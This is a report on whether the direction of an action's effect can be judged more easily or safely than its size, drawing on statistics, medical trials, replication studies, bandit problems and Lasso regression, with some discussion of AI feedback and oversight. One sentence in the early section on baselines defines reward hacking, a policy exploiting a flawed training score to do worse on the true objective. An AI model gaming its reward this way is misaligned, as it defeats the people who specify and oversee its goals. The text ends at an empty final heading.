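# Judging whether an action helps or harms without estimating how much

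## What it means to say an action helps or harms

An action helps if it makes things better than they would otherwise have been, and harms if it makes them worse. A doctor choosing a drug, a company testing a new web page and an AI system about to edit a user's files can all ask whether a change would help or harm without asking by how much. Some researchers in statistics, medicine and AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act on what people actually want) think the direction of a change deserves attention by itself. It may be easier to judge than the size, and an overseer who relies on it alone may run fewer risks. Whether either claim is true depends a good deal on what "better than otherwise" means.

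### Objective, baseline and effect

The *objective* is the quantity by which someone judges outcomes, such as a patient's survival, a commuter's time or a user's true preferences. The *baseline action* is the alternative to the action in question, often doing nothing. The *effect* is the objective's value after the action minus its value after the baseline action. The effect's *sign*, or direction, is whether it is positive, negative or zero. Its *magnitude* is its size, ignoring the sign. A *sign error* is judging a harmful action helpful, or a helpful one harmful.

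Suppose a woman can reach her office in 20 minutes by train, 25 by bicycle or 40 by car, and cares only about minutes saved. Cycling has an effect of +15 if she would otherwise have driven, but −5 if she would otherwise have taken the train. The ride takes 25 minutes either way, but the sign changes because the baseline action is different.

The same thing happens with higher stakes in an example from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022). A self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. It allows its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to respond to an alert, but it will hit the obstacle within 8. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. If the objective is Bob's health, the effect is positive against a baseline of doing nothing, since the collision would have hurt him much more. Bob prefers a baseline in which the car alerts him, claiming that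 he would have swerved around the obstacle and come out unhurt. The timings make that doubtful, but if he is right, the effect against that baseline is negative.

More data about the crash would help settle whether Bob could have swerved, but not which baseline is the proper one. Beckers and colleagues define harm in a way that allows for this disagreement. Under their definition, an event harms someone when it brings their utility (a number for how good an outcome is for them) below a default level, and people may disagree about the default. Their other example is a patient who dies after an automated scan reader misses an operable tumor. The family compares the death with what a human reader would have found, while the hospital compares it only with what could have happened under its policy of using the system, which is more accurate than people overall.

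Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, also measure harm against a chosen default. The default is a placebo when the question is about a medicine, and standard clinical practice when it is about negligence. In AI research, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm an AI system expects from a decision relative to a baseline decision. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts an existing definition of reward hacking, the exploitation of a flawed training score. Under that definition, hacking occurs when the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that is best by the flawed score does worse on the true objective than a reference policy, by any amount. Penalties for side effects in AI agents also need a baseline, and choosing one has caused problems.

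### Three meanings of "helps"

With the objective and baseline fixed, the effect is still uncertain in nearly every case of interest. Write Δ for it. "The action helps" can then mean any of these:

- The expected effect is positive: E[Δ] > 0, where E is the average over the possibilities, each weighted by its probability.
- The effect is more likely positive than not: P(Δ > 0) > 1/2. Where many effects are exactly zero, writers usually ask instead whether P(Δ > 0) exceeds P(Δ < 0).
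- The effect is positive in every case considered, whether the cases are people or ways the world might turn out.

The third meaning implies the other two, but neither of the first two implies the other. For example, an action that gains 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.01 helps 99 times in 100, but its expected effect is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01. Such an action can also look good, because someone who watches fifty independent trials has about a 60% chance of seeing only gains.

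Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who assures his boss that the market will go up but has bet on its going down. The boss is angry, but the trader has not contradicted himself, because a rise was more probable and a fall, if it came, might be very large. Conversely, a venture investment or long-shot option can be worth buying even though it almost never pays. Taleb objects that psychologists and economists treat the probability of an event as if it were the expected payoff. The size of the resulting error depends on the distribution. For a bell curve, the expected payoff from exceeding a high threshold is close to the threshold times the probability of exceeding it. For a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with tail index α, the expected payoff is that product multiplied by α/(α − 1), which is more than seven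 at α = 1.15, a value Taleb uses for illustration.

An action can help on average and still have less than an even chance of helping a given person, even when none of the possible outcomes is a disaster. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) gives a case where the average effect is positive but the chance that a given person benefits is 49.75%.

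Sometimes the first two meanings do agree. If the only outcomes are recovery and death, scored 1 and 0, then Δ can only be 1, 0 or −1, and E[Δ] is simply P(Δ = 1) − P(Δ = −1). Every gain is as large as every loss, so counting them is the same as adding them up. With a third possible outcome this breaks down, and Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show how badly with an invented choice among tuberculosis treatments. They rank six outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects):

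| Option | Outcomes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 keep latent disease (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get extensively resistant disease (2), 1/2 cured with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get multidrug-resistant disease (3), 1/6 cured without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

Strong antibiotics leave a patient better off than no treatment with probability between 1/2 and 2/3. We know only a range because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Weak antibiotics are better than strong ones with probability in the same range, yet going untreated is better than taking weak antibiotics with probability between 2/3 and 5/6. A doctor who always switches to whatever is more likely to help than harm can therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics to weak ones, and end up with a treatment that is probably worse than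 none. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) calls this way of comparing options statistical preference, and describes its usefulness for decisions as doubtful because it can produce cycles like this one.

Expected effects cannot form a cycle, but the *sign* of an expected effect can depend on the *sizes* that someone assigns to the outcomes. In the same example, the ranks only give the order of the outcomes. Sawant and Stensrud replace them with scores that keep this order but change the gaps. With scores of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come out best and no treatment worst. With 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order of the treatments is completely reversed. A judge who answers "is this better on average?" has therefore weighed magnitudes, even if the answer is one word.

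However, if an action is at least as likely as the baseline action to reach or exceed every level of outcome, and more likely for at least one level, its expected effect is positive on any scoring that gives better outcomes higher scores. Decision theorists call this first-order stochastic dominance. None of the three tuberculosis options dominates another, which is why the scoring can put them in any order.

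The third meaning, help in every case, is the strictest and the hardest to check. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, imagines a website test in which the click rate is 50% on both the old page and the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have won over half the users and lost the other half. The average effect is zero either way, and except in degenerate cases, even unlimited trial data can only narrow the fraction of people made worse off to a range. That fraction can matter even when average effects are equal. Richens and colleagues compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while the other cures 80% and kills 20%. Both bring survival to 80%, an expected effect of +0.3. The first never leaves anyone worse off, but the second kills some patients who would have lived without it, amounting to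 10% of all patients.

If outcomes involve real chance, almost no action is certain to avoid harm. Suppose a drug raises a particular patient's chance of recovery from 0.3 to 0.8, and the patient's outcomes with and without the drug are independent. Then the probability that the patient dies on the drug but would have recovered without it is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) makes the general point that harm in this sense has positive probability even for patients whose chances the treatment improves.

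Statisticians disagree about which meaning should guide treatment decisions. According to *Quantifying Harm* (2022), one side treats exactly when the average effect is positive, while the other also weighs the probability of benefit against that of harm. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, defend the first rule, arguing that no other rule produces more recoveries. That seems right if recoveries are the objective. Someone who still prefers the treatment that never kills has a different objective, in which a death the doctor causes counts for more than a death from the disease.

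### Verdicts as training data

AI developers collect judgments of better and worse in bulk, and this report uses some of their terms. *Ordinal feedback* only ranks options, as in "A is better than B". *Cardinal feedback* measures how much better. An ordinal verdict on two options is a sign if we treat one option as the action and the other as the baseline. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for an objective that nobody can measure directly, as clicks are for a reader's satisfaction.

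A *reward model* is a proxy that developers train on feedback to score an AI system's outputs. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains the system to score well on a reward model built from human judgments, usually ordinal ones. In an early version by Christiano and colleagues (*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, 2017), a human overseer said which of two stretches of behavior was preferable. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that the method arose mainly for problems whose goals are hard to specify. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) uses no reward model. According to *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the system earns reward only when a checker, such as a set of software tests, finds its answer correct.

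### When the sign settles the decision

The sign of the expected effect is enough to decide between two options when neither costs anything, only one objective matters, and the choice doesn't limit choices elsewhere. In *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) write the rule as acting if the expected effect for people with these characteristics is above zero. If the true effect is +1, a model that estimates −0.5 is much closer to the truth than one that estimates +6, but it leads to the wrong choice because its estimate has the wrong sign.

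The size of an effect still matters when evaluating how good the advice was. The loss from a wrong judgment equals the size of the effect, so many mistakes about trivial effects can do less damage than one mistake about a large effect. Fernández-Loría, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models*, therefore weight each mistake by how far the true effect lies from the cutoff.

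A cost raises the cutoff for acting above zero. If a firm will send an offer only to customers whose chance of buying rises by at least 1%, knowing only that the chance rises is not enough to decide. When the firm knows the cost, it can ask whether the offer raises profit instead of purchases, and then the sign of the effect is enough. But the judge must also know the cost, in the same units as the benefit.

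When a budget covers only 1,000 of the 3,000 people who would benefit from treatment, knowing that each would benefit doesn't show whom to treat. The decision-maker needs a ranking, but only one good enough to separate the top thousand from the others, so precise effect sizes are still unnecessary, as Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out. They become necessary when costs differ from person to person. A gain of 30 that costs 25 is a worse buy than a gain of 20 that costs 5, but neither the signs of the gains nor their order would show this.

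Some actions help in one way and harm in another. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) cites a lung cancer trial in which adding pembrolizumab to chemotherapy improved survival, while severe adverse events occurred in 67.2% of patients, against 65.8% on placebo. A doctor who knows only that survival and adverse events both rose can't tell whether to recommend the drug. Knowing that severe adverse events rose by 1.4 percentage points helps a great deal with that decision.

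Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, find the same problem in the training of language models. In their illustration, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and a rival has slightly better style on two others. The rival wins two prompts to one, but the first model is far ahead if the correction is valued at 100 and each improvement in style at 0.2.

### Why alignment researchers might want only the sign

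Despite those exceptions, judging only whether an action helps or harms is appealing in alignment because a person overseeing an AI system, like most people, knows human values well enough to recognize many improvements but not well enough to specify how much of a user's time a given loss of privacy is worth. Two overseers may disagree about how readily an assistant should volunteer bad news and still agree that it should do so more than it does now.

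An overseer can sometimes tell whether an action helps without knowing how much. Suppose an action improves one thing people care about by 3 and worsens another by 1, and the overseer is unsure whether the first matters half as much as the second or twice as much. With weights of 1 and 2, the effect is 3 − 2 = 1. With weights of 2 and 1, it is 6 − 1 = 5. The effect is positive either way, although its size varies by a factor of five. But if the loss is 4 instead of 1, the same two sets of weights give −5 and +2, so the overseer cannot tell whether the action helps or harms without knowing the relative weights.

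There are also practical reasons not to estimate how much an action helps or harms. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Whitfill and Slocum report that earlier alignment work avoided cardinal feedback for fear that people's numbers would be noisy, hard to calibrate and tiring to produce, though they think this fear is exaggerated.

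These arguments bear on whether the sign is *easier* to judge than the size, meaning that a judge can get it right with less data, weaker assumptions or a poorer grasp of human values. Whether relying on the sign alone is *safer* is a separate question, about what happens when an overseer or an AI system acts only on such verdicts. The answers can differ. An observer will easily and correctly find that the action with the 1% chance of losing 1,000 usually helps, but anyone who acts on that verdict loses 9.01 each time on average. When an effect is very close to zero, its sign may be almost impossible to determine, but very little depends on it in a single choice.

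## How much data the sign of an effect needs, compared with its size

Whether finding the sign of an effect takes less data than estimating its size depends on how precise the estimate must be. It also depends on whether that precision is defined as a percentage of the effect or in fixed units, such as minutes or dollars.

### Sample sizes

Suppose a researcher makes n independent measurements of an action's effect. They have mean m, which is the true expected effect, and standard deviation s, which is their typical spread around m. The researcher averages them and takes the sign of the average as the verdict. Unless n is small, the average roughly follows a bell curve centered on m with a standard deviation of s/√n, which statisticians call the standard error. The verdict is wrong if the average lands on the far side of zero, and zero is √n|m|/s standard errors away from m. So the probability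 of a wrong sign is

Φ(−√n|m|/s),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 produces a value below x.

Getting the sign right with 95% probability takes about 2.7(s/m)² measurements, because Φ(−1.645) is 5% and 1.645² is about 2.7. Estimating m to within 10% with the same probability takes about 384(s/m)² measurements, because 1.96 standard errors must be no larger than 0.1|m|. Estimating m to within 0.1s takes about 385 measurements whatever m is.

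| True effect | Right sign | Size to within 10% | Size to within 0.1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2s | 68 | 9,600 | 385 |
| 0.01s | 27,000 | 3.8 million | 385 |

Estimating the size of an effect to within 10% always takes about 142 times as much data as finding its sign. An average gets the sign wrong only if it misses m by more than 100% in one particular direction. Ten times the precision takes a hundred times the data, and guarding against misses in both directions adds the remaining factor of about 1.4. Extra data also reduces the chance of a wrong sign faster than it reduces the error in the size. For an effect of 0.2s, going from 68 measurements to 272 cuts the chance of a wrong sign from 5% to about 1 in 2,000, but only halves the typical error in the size.

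When an effect is close to zero, estimating its size to within a fixed distance takes less data than finding its sign. With 385 measurements of an effect of 0.01s, the researcher can tell that the effect is small, but will still get its sign wrong 42% of the time. In general, finding the sign takes less data than estimating the size to within a distance e only when the effect is larger than about 0.84e.

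It is also harder to plan how much data to collect for the sign, because the number of measurements needed depends on m, which nobody knows yet. A researcher who knows s can calculate in advance how many measurements a fixed precision requires. Rice and Krakauer (2022) point out in *Three-Decision Methods* that however large a study is, some effects are so small that its conclusion about the sign is little more likely to be right than a guess.

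### What a wrong sign costs

Choosing the wrong one of two options loses |m|, the size of the effect, so someone who follows the estimated sign has an expected loss of |m| × Φ(−√n|m|/s). With 68 measurements, an effect of 0.2s gives a 5% chance of losing 0.2s, or 0.01s on average. An effect of 0.01s gives a 47% chance of losing 0.01s, or about 0.005s on average, which is half as much even though the estimated sign is wrong far more often.

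The expected loss is largest for effects of intermediate size. If x = √n|m|/s, the expected loss is (s/√n) × xΦ(−x), and xΦ(−x) peaks at about 0.17 when x is about 0.75. The chance of a wrong sign is then 23%. So the expected loss is at most about 0.17s/√n, which is 0.02s for 68 measurements, and the chooser doesn't need to know how large the effect is to use this bound.

This is a good argument for acting on estimated signs, but it assumes that the measurements have no bias. If they are off by b on average, and b is larger in magnitude than m and has the opposite sign, then more data makes the researcher more confident in the wrong sign. The upper bound on the expected loss becomes |b| + 0.17s/√n, and no amount of data brings it below |b|. A loss of that size may be tolerable for one action, but the same bias can do much more damage when it recurs over many.

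The bell curve can also be a poor approximation. The earlier action, which usually gains 1 but has a 1% chance of losing 1,000, has a mean of −9.01 and a standard deviation of about 100, so the formula gives a 26% chance of a wrong sign after 50 trials. The true chance is 60%, because that is the chance that all 50 trials are gains. It takes about 300 trials to bring it down to 5%.

The loss also has to be proportional to m, which it isn't if the action has a cost of its own.

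Finally, the cases the researcher measured have to resemble the ones in which someone will act. In *Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?*, Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023) checked how much this could matter in a comparison of gut cells from healthy people and people with ulcerative colitis. For thousands of genes, dropping less than 1% of the data could flip a result about the gene's activity, though some of these flips changed only whether the result was statistically significant. For hundreds of genes, dropping a single cell was enough. A standard error doesn't reveal this sensitivity, since it measures only the random variation from sampling one fixed population.

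### Significant results with the wrong sign

Researchers often report an effect's direction only when their estimate is *statistically significant*, usually meaning more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is zero, this happens 5% of the time. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) call it a *Type S* (sign) error when a significant estimate has the wrong sign, and a *Type M* (magnitude) error when it overstates the size of the effect. They measure overstatement by the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true size.

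Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 parents. Among parents whom interviewers had rated most attractive, 56% of first children were girls, against 48% for everyone else. The difference of 8 percentage points was statistically significant, with a standard error of 3.3 points. But most known influences on the sex ratio at birth shift it by less than 2 points, and Gelman and Carlin expected any real difference to be well under 1 point.

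If the true difference is 0.1 points, 2.7% of surveys like this one would find a significant difference in the right direction and 2.3% in the wrong direction. A significant result would have the wrong sign 46% of the time and would be 77 times too large on average. Even if the true difference were 1 point, a significant result would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and be 8 times too large. Gelman and Carlin estimate that studying a difference of 0.1 points would take at least a million people.

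Their other example is a 2012 election survey that found a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle. The standard error was 8.1 points, and they thought a true difference of more than about 2 points was implausible.

The table gives both examples along with some larger effects, using Gelman and Carlin's formulas. *Power* is the chance of a significant result.

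| True effect, in standard errors | Power | Wrong sign, if significant | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 80% | 0.0001% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 52% | 0.007% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 17% | 0.9% | 2.5 |
| 0.65 | 10% | 4.5% | 3.7 |
| 0.25 (voting, if 2 points) | 6% | 24% | 9.7 |
| 0.03 (sex ratio, if 0.1 points) | 5% | 46% | 77 |

As studies get weaker, their estimates of an effect's size become unreliable well before their estimates of its sign do. When the true effect is one standard error, a significant result almost always has the right sign but overstates the size by a factor of two and a half on average. Part of the reason is that reporting only significant results makes the signs more reliable and the sizes less so. If researchers reported every estimate of such an effect, 16% would have the wrong sign and the average size would be only about 1.2 times too large.

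To use this table, a researcher has to guess the true effect. In *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error*, van Zwet and Gelman (2020) avoid guessing separately for each study by looking at how large effects were, relative to their standard errors, in many similar studies. They used 86 psychology replications and 178 phase 3 trials, which are large, late-stage tests of new treatments. For an estimate 1.96 standard errors from zero, they put the chance of a wrong sign at about 9% in psychology and 3% in the trials. They would divide the estimated effect by 1.7 in psychology and by 1.15 in the trials.

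Medical trials in general seem to have lower power than phase 3 trials. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) analyzed 23,747 estimates from trials in the Cochrane database of medical reviews. They estimated the median power at 13%, which falls between the rows for 0.65 and 1 standard errors, and found that barely significant estimates overstate effects by a factor of 1.7.

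*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that instead of using these error rates, researchers who doubt that any effect is exactly zero should test whether the effect exceeds some minimum worth caring about. In *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors* (2016), Gelman writes that he wouldn't typically use the tools himself, since he prefers not to summarize data by statistical significance at all. Neither objection changes the arithmetic in the table, but testing against a minimum effect requires a judgment about size.

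### Allowing "not yet known"

A researcher who doesn't have to choose immediately can decline to give a direction. Jones and Tukey (2000), in *A sensible formulation of the significance test*, made this a possible outcome of the test and dropped the hypothesis that the effect is exactly zero, which they considered unrealistic. According to a summary quoted in *On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023), a significant result settles the direction, and any other result means that the sign is "not yet determined".

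Rice and Krakauer justify three-way verdicts by assigning penalties: 0 for a correct sign, 1 for a wrong sign, and α/2 for no verdict, where α is the significance level. At the usual level of 5%, one wrong sign is therefore as bad as 40 missing verdicts, and it is worth naming a direction only when the chance of being wrong is below 2.5%. A test with less than about 12% power then does worse than never giving a verdict, so they call such tests "futile". The median trial in the Cochrane data has 13% power, just above that threshold.

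This result is compatible with the earlier one, that following the estimated sign does little harm when effects are tiny, because the two calculations weight mistakes differently. Rice and Krakauer treat every wrong sign as equally bad, while the earlier calculation weighted each one in proportion to the size of the effect. Someone who has to pick one of two web pages today loses little by choosing wrongly if the pages are nearly equal. But for a scientist testing a theory that predicts a positive effect, a small negative effect reported as positive may be as misleading as a large one.

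*Classification testing* (Eggers and Li, 2026) extends the three-way verdict to sizes. In its sign test, the researcher calls an effect positive or negative if the estimate is at least 1.645 standard errors from zero. The threshold can be lower than 1.96 because an effect has only one wrong sign, so a 5% allowance for error doesn't have to be split between two directions. In its sign-and-magnitude test, the researcher chooses a cutoff δ and asks whether the effect is substantial and positive (at least δ), substantial and negative (at most −δ), or negligible (in between). Either test can be inconclusive.

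They applied both tests to an experiment that exposed regular Fox News viewers to CNN and measured 32 outcomes. They set δ at 0.15 standard deviations. An ordinary significance test found 16 significant effects. Together, the new tests reached some conclusion about 29 outcomes:

- For 15 outcomes, the data showed the direction but not whether the effect was substantial.
- For 11, they showed that the effect was negligible but not which direction it went.
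- For 2, they showed an effect that was both positive and substantial.
- For 1, the sign test gave "positive" and the other test gave "negligible".

According to the formula, when an effect is near zero, a limit on its size is easier to establish than its sign. The 11 negligible effects are real examples of this. For the 15, the sign is easier to establish than a limit on the size.

Both tests keep the chance of a wrong classification at or below 5%, but more than 5% of the verdicts can be wrong. Eggers and Li note that the share of wrong verdicts also depends on which effects researchers study, and can be arbitrarily high. In the sex-ratio example, very few surveys would produce a significant result in the wrong direction, but these would make up almost half of the significant results.

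### Sorting many options

Often we need to sort many options into those better and those worse than a baseline, with a limited number of trials to divide among them. Statisticians call this a thresholding bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier, 2016) compares it to an exam, where everyone above the pass mark passes, rather than a contest for the top few places. For example, a firm keeps every machine that earns more than it costs to run.

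They measure the difficulty of the problem by

H = Σ 1/(|μᵢ − τ| + ε)²,

where μᵢ is the average result of option i, τ is the threshold, and ε is a margin within which mistakes don't count. With T trials in total, the chance of misclassifying at least one option falls roughly as exp(−T/H), apart from constants and slowly growing terms. Locatelli and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better, even if it starts out with the distance of every option from the threshold and only has to find out which side each is on.

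The options closest to the threshold account for most of the difficulty. Suppose three options lie 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 from it, and the margin ε is zero. Then H = 4 + 25 + 400 = 429, and the closest option contributes 93% of the total. If ε is 0.1, H is about 58. Ignoring the sign of very small effects makes the problem more than seven times easier in this example, but choosing ε requires some idea of which effects are too small to matter.

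Their algorithm tries every option once, then gives each later trial to the option with the smallest value of √(its trials so far) × (its estimated distance from the threshold + ε). Options whose signs are less certain therefore get more trials, while the estimates for options clearly above or below the threshold stay rough. To estimate all the sizes with the same precision, a researcher would instead divide the trials evenly among equally noisy options.

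In this version of the problem, a single mistake counts as complete failure, which is a harsh standard when sorting thousands of options. *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret* (Tao, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that instead minimizes the expected number of misclassified options. This measure still counts a mistake about a trivial difference the same as a mistake about a large one.

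### Whether directions replicate better than sizes

All of these formulas describe idealized studies. Large replication projects show how well published directions and sizes hold up in practice.

In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues repeated studies from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, all of which had reported positive results. Most of the new studies were large enough to be almost certain of detecting an effect of the original size. With each paper counted equally, 49.3% of the replications found a significant effect in the same pattern as the original, 9.7% found one in the opposite pattern, and 40.4% found no significant effect. The median effect size fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

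Directions held up better than sizes. When a replication gave a clear direction, it agreed with the original about five times in six, even though the typical effect was less than half as large. But for two papers in five, the replication didn't give a clear direction, and significantly opposite results were too common to put down to chance. If all the true effects had been zero, only about 2.5% of replications would have produced them. Some of the original studies may have had the wrong sign. In others, the effect may differ between the people in the original study and those in the replication, since, as Gelman and Carlin note, a small effect can be positive in one population and negative in another.

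Two studies may estimate effects with opposite signs even when the true effects have the same sign. For independent studies, Miller, Molinari and Stoye (2024), in *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters*, recommend concluding that the signs differ only if the estimates have opposite signs and each is more than 1.64 standard errors from zero. A clear positive result followed by a weak negative one doesn't meet that standard.

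The direction of an effect also varies less than its size when analysts use different methods. In a related project, at least five analysts independently reanalyzed the data from each of 100 papers, using methods they chose themselves. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect size, and 57% came within 0.2. Yet 74% reached the same conclusion as the original paper, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and only 2% found the opposite effect. This suggests that analysts' choices rarely reverse the direction of an effect. But the analysts all used the original data, so if that data showed the wrong direction by chance, most of them would have repeated the error.

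Online experiments show that people are poor at judging whether a change will help or harm before they have data. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page or product to randomly chosen users and compares a metric such as sales. Companies mostly test changes that someone expects to help. Kohavi and Thomke reported in *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (2017) that about a third of Microsoft's experiments had positive results, a third were neutral and a third were negative. So when a change at Microsoft made a clear difference, it helped as expected only about half the time. At Google and Bing, only 10% to 20% of experiments had positive results.

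Finding the sign of a small effect can take a lot of data. Suppose 5% of visitors buy something and a new page changes that by 0.1 percentage points. Comparing two separate groups takes twice as many measurements in each group as the earlier formula gives, so the company needs about 257,000 visitors per version to get the sign right with 95% probability. A large website can collect that many in a day, but few medical trials or surveys are nearly that large.

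## Recovering signs in regression with many variables

Researchers often have a long list of candidate causes and suspect that only a few matter. *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression* (Chatterjee, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2025) analyzes 559 biomarkers from only 81 patients, 61 of whom had cancer. In problems like this, a researcher wants to know which variables raise the outcome, which lower it and which have no effect.

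The usual model is y = β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ + noise. Of the p candidate variables, k have nonzero coefficients, and the researcher has n observations. The coefficient βⱼ is the expected change in y when xⱼ rises by one unit and the other variables stay fixed. Its sign gives the direction of a causal effect only under further assumptions, which we take to hold for now.

Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients that minimize the squared prediction error. It almost never estimates a coefficient as exactly zero, and when there are more variables than observations it has no unique solution.

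### The Lasso and its penalty

The *Lasso*, which Tibshirani introduced in 1996, minimizes

average squared prediction error + λ(|b₁| + … + |bₚ|),

where b₁ to bₚ are the estimated coefficients and λ is a penalty that the researcher chooses. A variable gets a nonzero coefficient only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. A larger λ produces more zeros, and also shrinks the remaining coefficients toward zero.

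Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, study when the lasso is *sign consistent*, meaning that the probability of getting every sign right approaches one as the data grow. They count zero as a sign, so the lasso must tell positive coefficients from negative ones and also give every irrelevant variable a coefficient of exactly zero, which is the harder task.

### The irrepresentable condition

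Zhao and Yu prove that, apart from a technicality, the Lasso is sign consistent exactly when the data satisfy what they call the irrepresentable condition. To check it for an irrelevant variable, regress that variable on the relevant ones. Multiply each resulting coefficient by +1 or −1, according to the sign of that relevant variable's true effect on y, and add them up. The total must be strictly between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant variable. In matrix form,

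|C₂₁C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₍₁₎)| < 1,

where C₁₁ contains the covariances among the relevant variables, C₂₁ those between irrelevant and relevant variables, and β₍₁₎ the nonzero coefficients.

In their example, x₁ and x₂ are independent with variance 1, and

x₃ = (2/3)x₁ + (2/3)x₂ + (1/3)noise.

Only x₁ and x₂ affect y. If their true coefficients are 2 and 3, the total for x₃ is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, which breaks the condition. If they are −2 and 3, the total is −2/3 + 2/3 = 0, which satisfies it. The table shows the Lasso estimates for unlimited data and λ = 0.1.

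| True coefficients | Total for x₃ | Lasso estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 0 | 4/3 | 1.85, 2.85, 0.15 |
| −2, 3, 0 | 0 | −1.95, 2.95, 0 |

The first row goes wrong because x₃ can substitute for x₁ and x₂ together with a smaller total coefficient. Giving x₃ a coefficient of t allows the other two to fall by 2t/3 each, so the sum of the coefficients' magnitudes falls by t/3. Predictions get slightly worse because x₃ contains noise of its own, but that loss is proportional to t², so for small enough t the reduction in the sum outweighs it. In the second row, the same substitution makes x₂'s coefficient smaller but x₁'s larger in magnitude, so the sum does not fall.

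Lowering λ to 0.01 shrinks x₃'s coefficient to 0.015, but no positive penalty makes it zero. As Zhao and Yu gradually relaxed the penalty in a simulation with 1,000 observations, x₃ entered the model before either real cause and never left. More generally, Wainwright (2009), in *Sharp Thresholds for High-Dimensional and Noisy Sparsity Recovery*, proves that when a total exceeds 1 and the noise is symmetric, the Lasso gets all the signs right at most half the time, for any penalty and sample size.

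In the first row, the Lasso gives both real causes the right sign, and its only mistake is to assign a small benefit to x₃, which is irrelevant. This mistake is less serious than labeling a harmful variable helpful, because anyone who acts on it wastes the effort of changing x₃ but doesn't harm the objective.

Whether real data satisfy the condition depends on how strongly the variables are correlated. With k relevant variables, it always holds if every correlation is below 1/(2k − 1) by some fixed proportion. For ten relevant variables, that means correlations below about 0.05. Zhao and Yu also generated random covariance matrices. With 32 variables, the condition held for 83% of the matrices when 4 variables were relevant, 22% when 8 were, and 1.3% when 16 were. With 256 variables and 64 relevant ones, it held for none of 1,000 matrices. By contrast, if variables form a sequence and their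 correlations fall off geometrically with distance, the condition holds for any number of relevant variables.

A researcher can't check the condition directly, since doing so requires knowing which variables matter and what their signs are.

### How large the effects and the sample must be

The Lasso can also miss small effects. When the variables are uncorrelated and have variance 1, it moves each least-squares estimate toward zero by λ/2 and sets any estimate smaller than that to zero. To keep out all p − k irrelevant variables, this cutoff must exceed the largest estimate that chance produces among them, which is roughly √(2 log(p − k)) standard errors. For 990 irrelevant variables, that is about 3.7 standard errors.

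A relevant effect exactly at the cutoff would be selected only half the time. By comparison, an effect of 1.645 standard errors is enough to get a single sign right with 95% probability. Picking a few real effects out of a thousand candidates therefore takes at least five times as much data per effect as finding one sign.

Correlations among the relevant variables make their signs harder to recover. According to a version of the theorem in *Counterfactual Operator Relevance for PDE Discovery* (2025), it is enough for the smallest relevant coefficient to exceed a noise term plus the penalty times a factor that depends on those correlations. The factor is 1 for uncorrelated variables and 10 for two variables with a correlation of 0.9.

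If the effects are large enough, Wainwright's result gives the number of observations needed. For independent, normally distributed variables, the Lasso almost always recovers every sign when n is clearly above

2k log(p − k),

and almost always fails when n is clearly below it. This is a limit for large problems, but in simulations with 128 to 512 variables, the success rate already rose steeply near the predicted point. For p = 1,000 and k = 10, the formula gives about 138 observations. An earlier version of the work, Wainwright's *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* (2006), adds k + 1 to the formula, making it 149.

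By this formula, the required number of observations grows slowly as irrelevant candidates are added. Going from a thousand candidates to a million only doubles it, to about 276, and so does going from 10 relevant variables to 20. When relevant variables are a vanishing fraction of the candidates, no other method can reduce the requirement by more than a constant factor, even one that searches every possible subset.

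### Accurate sizes with the wrong signs

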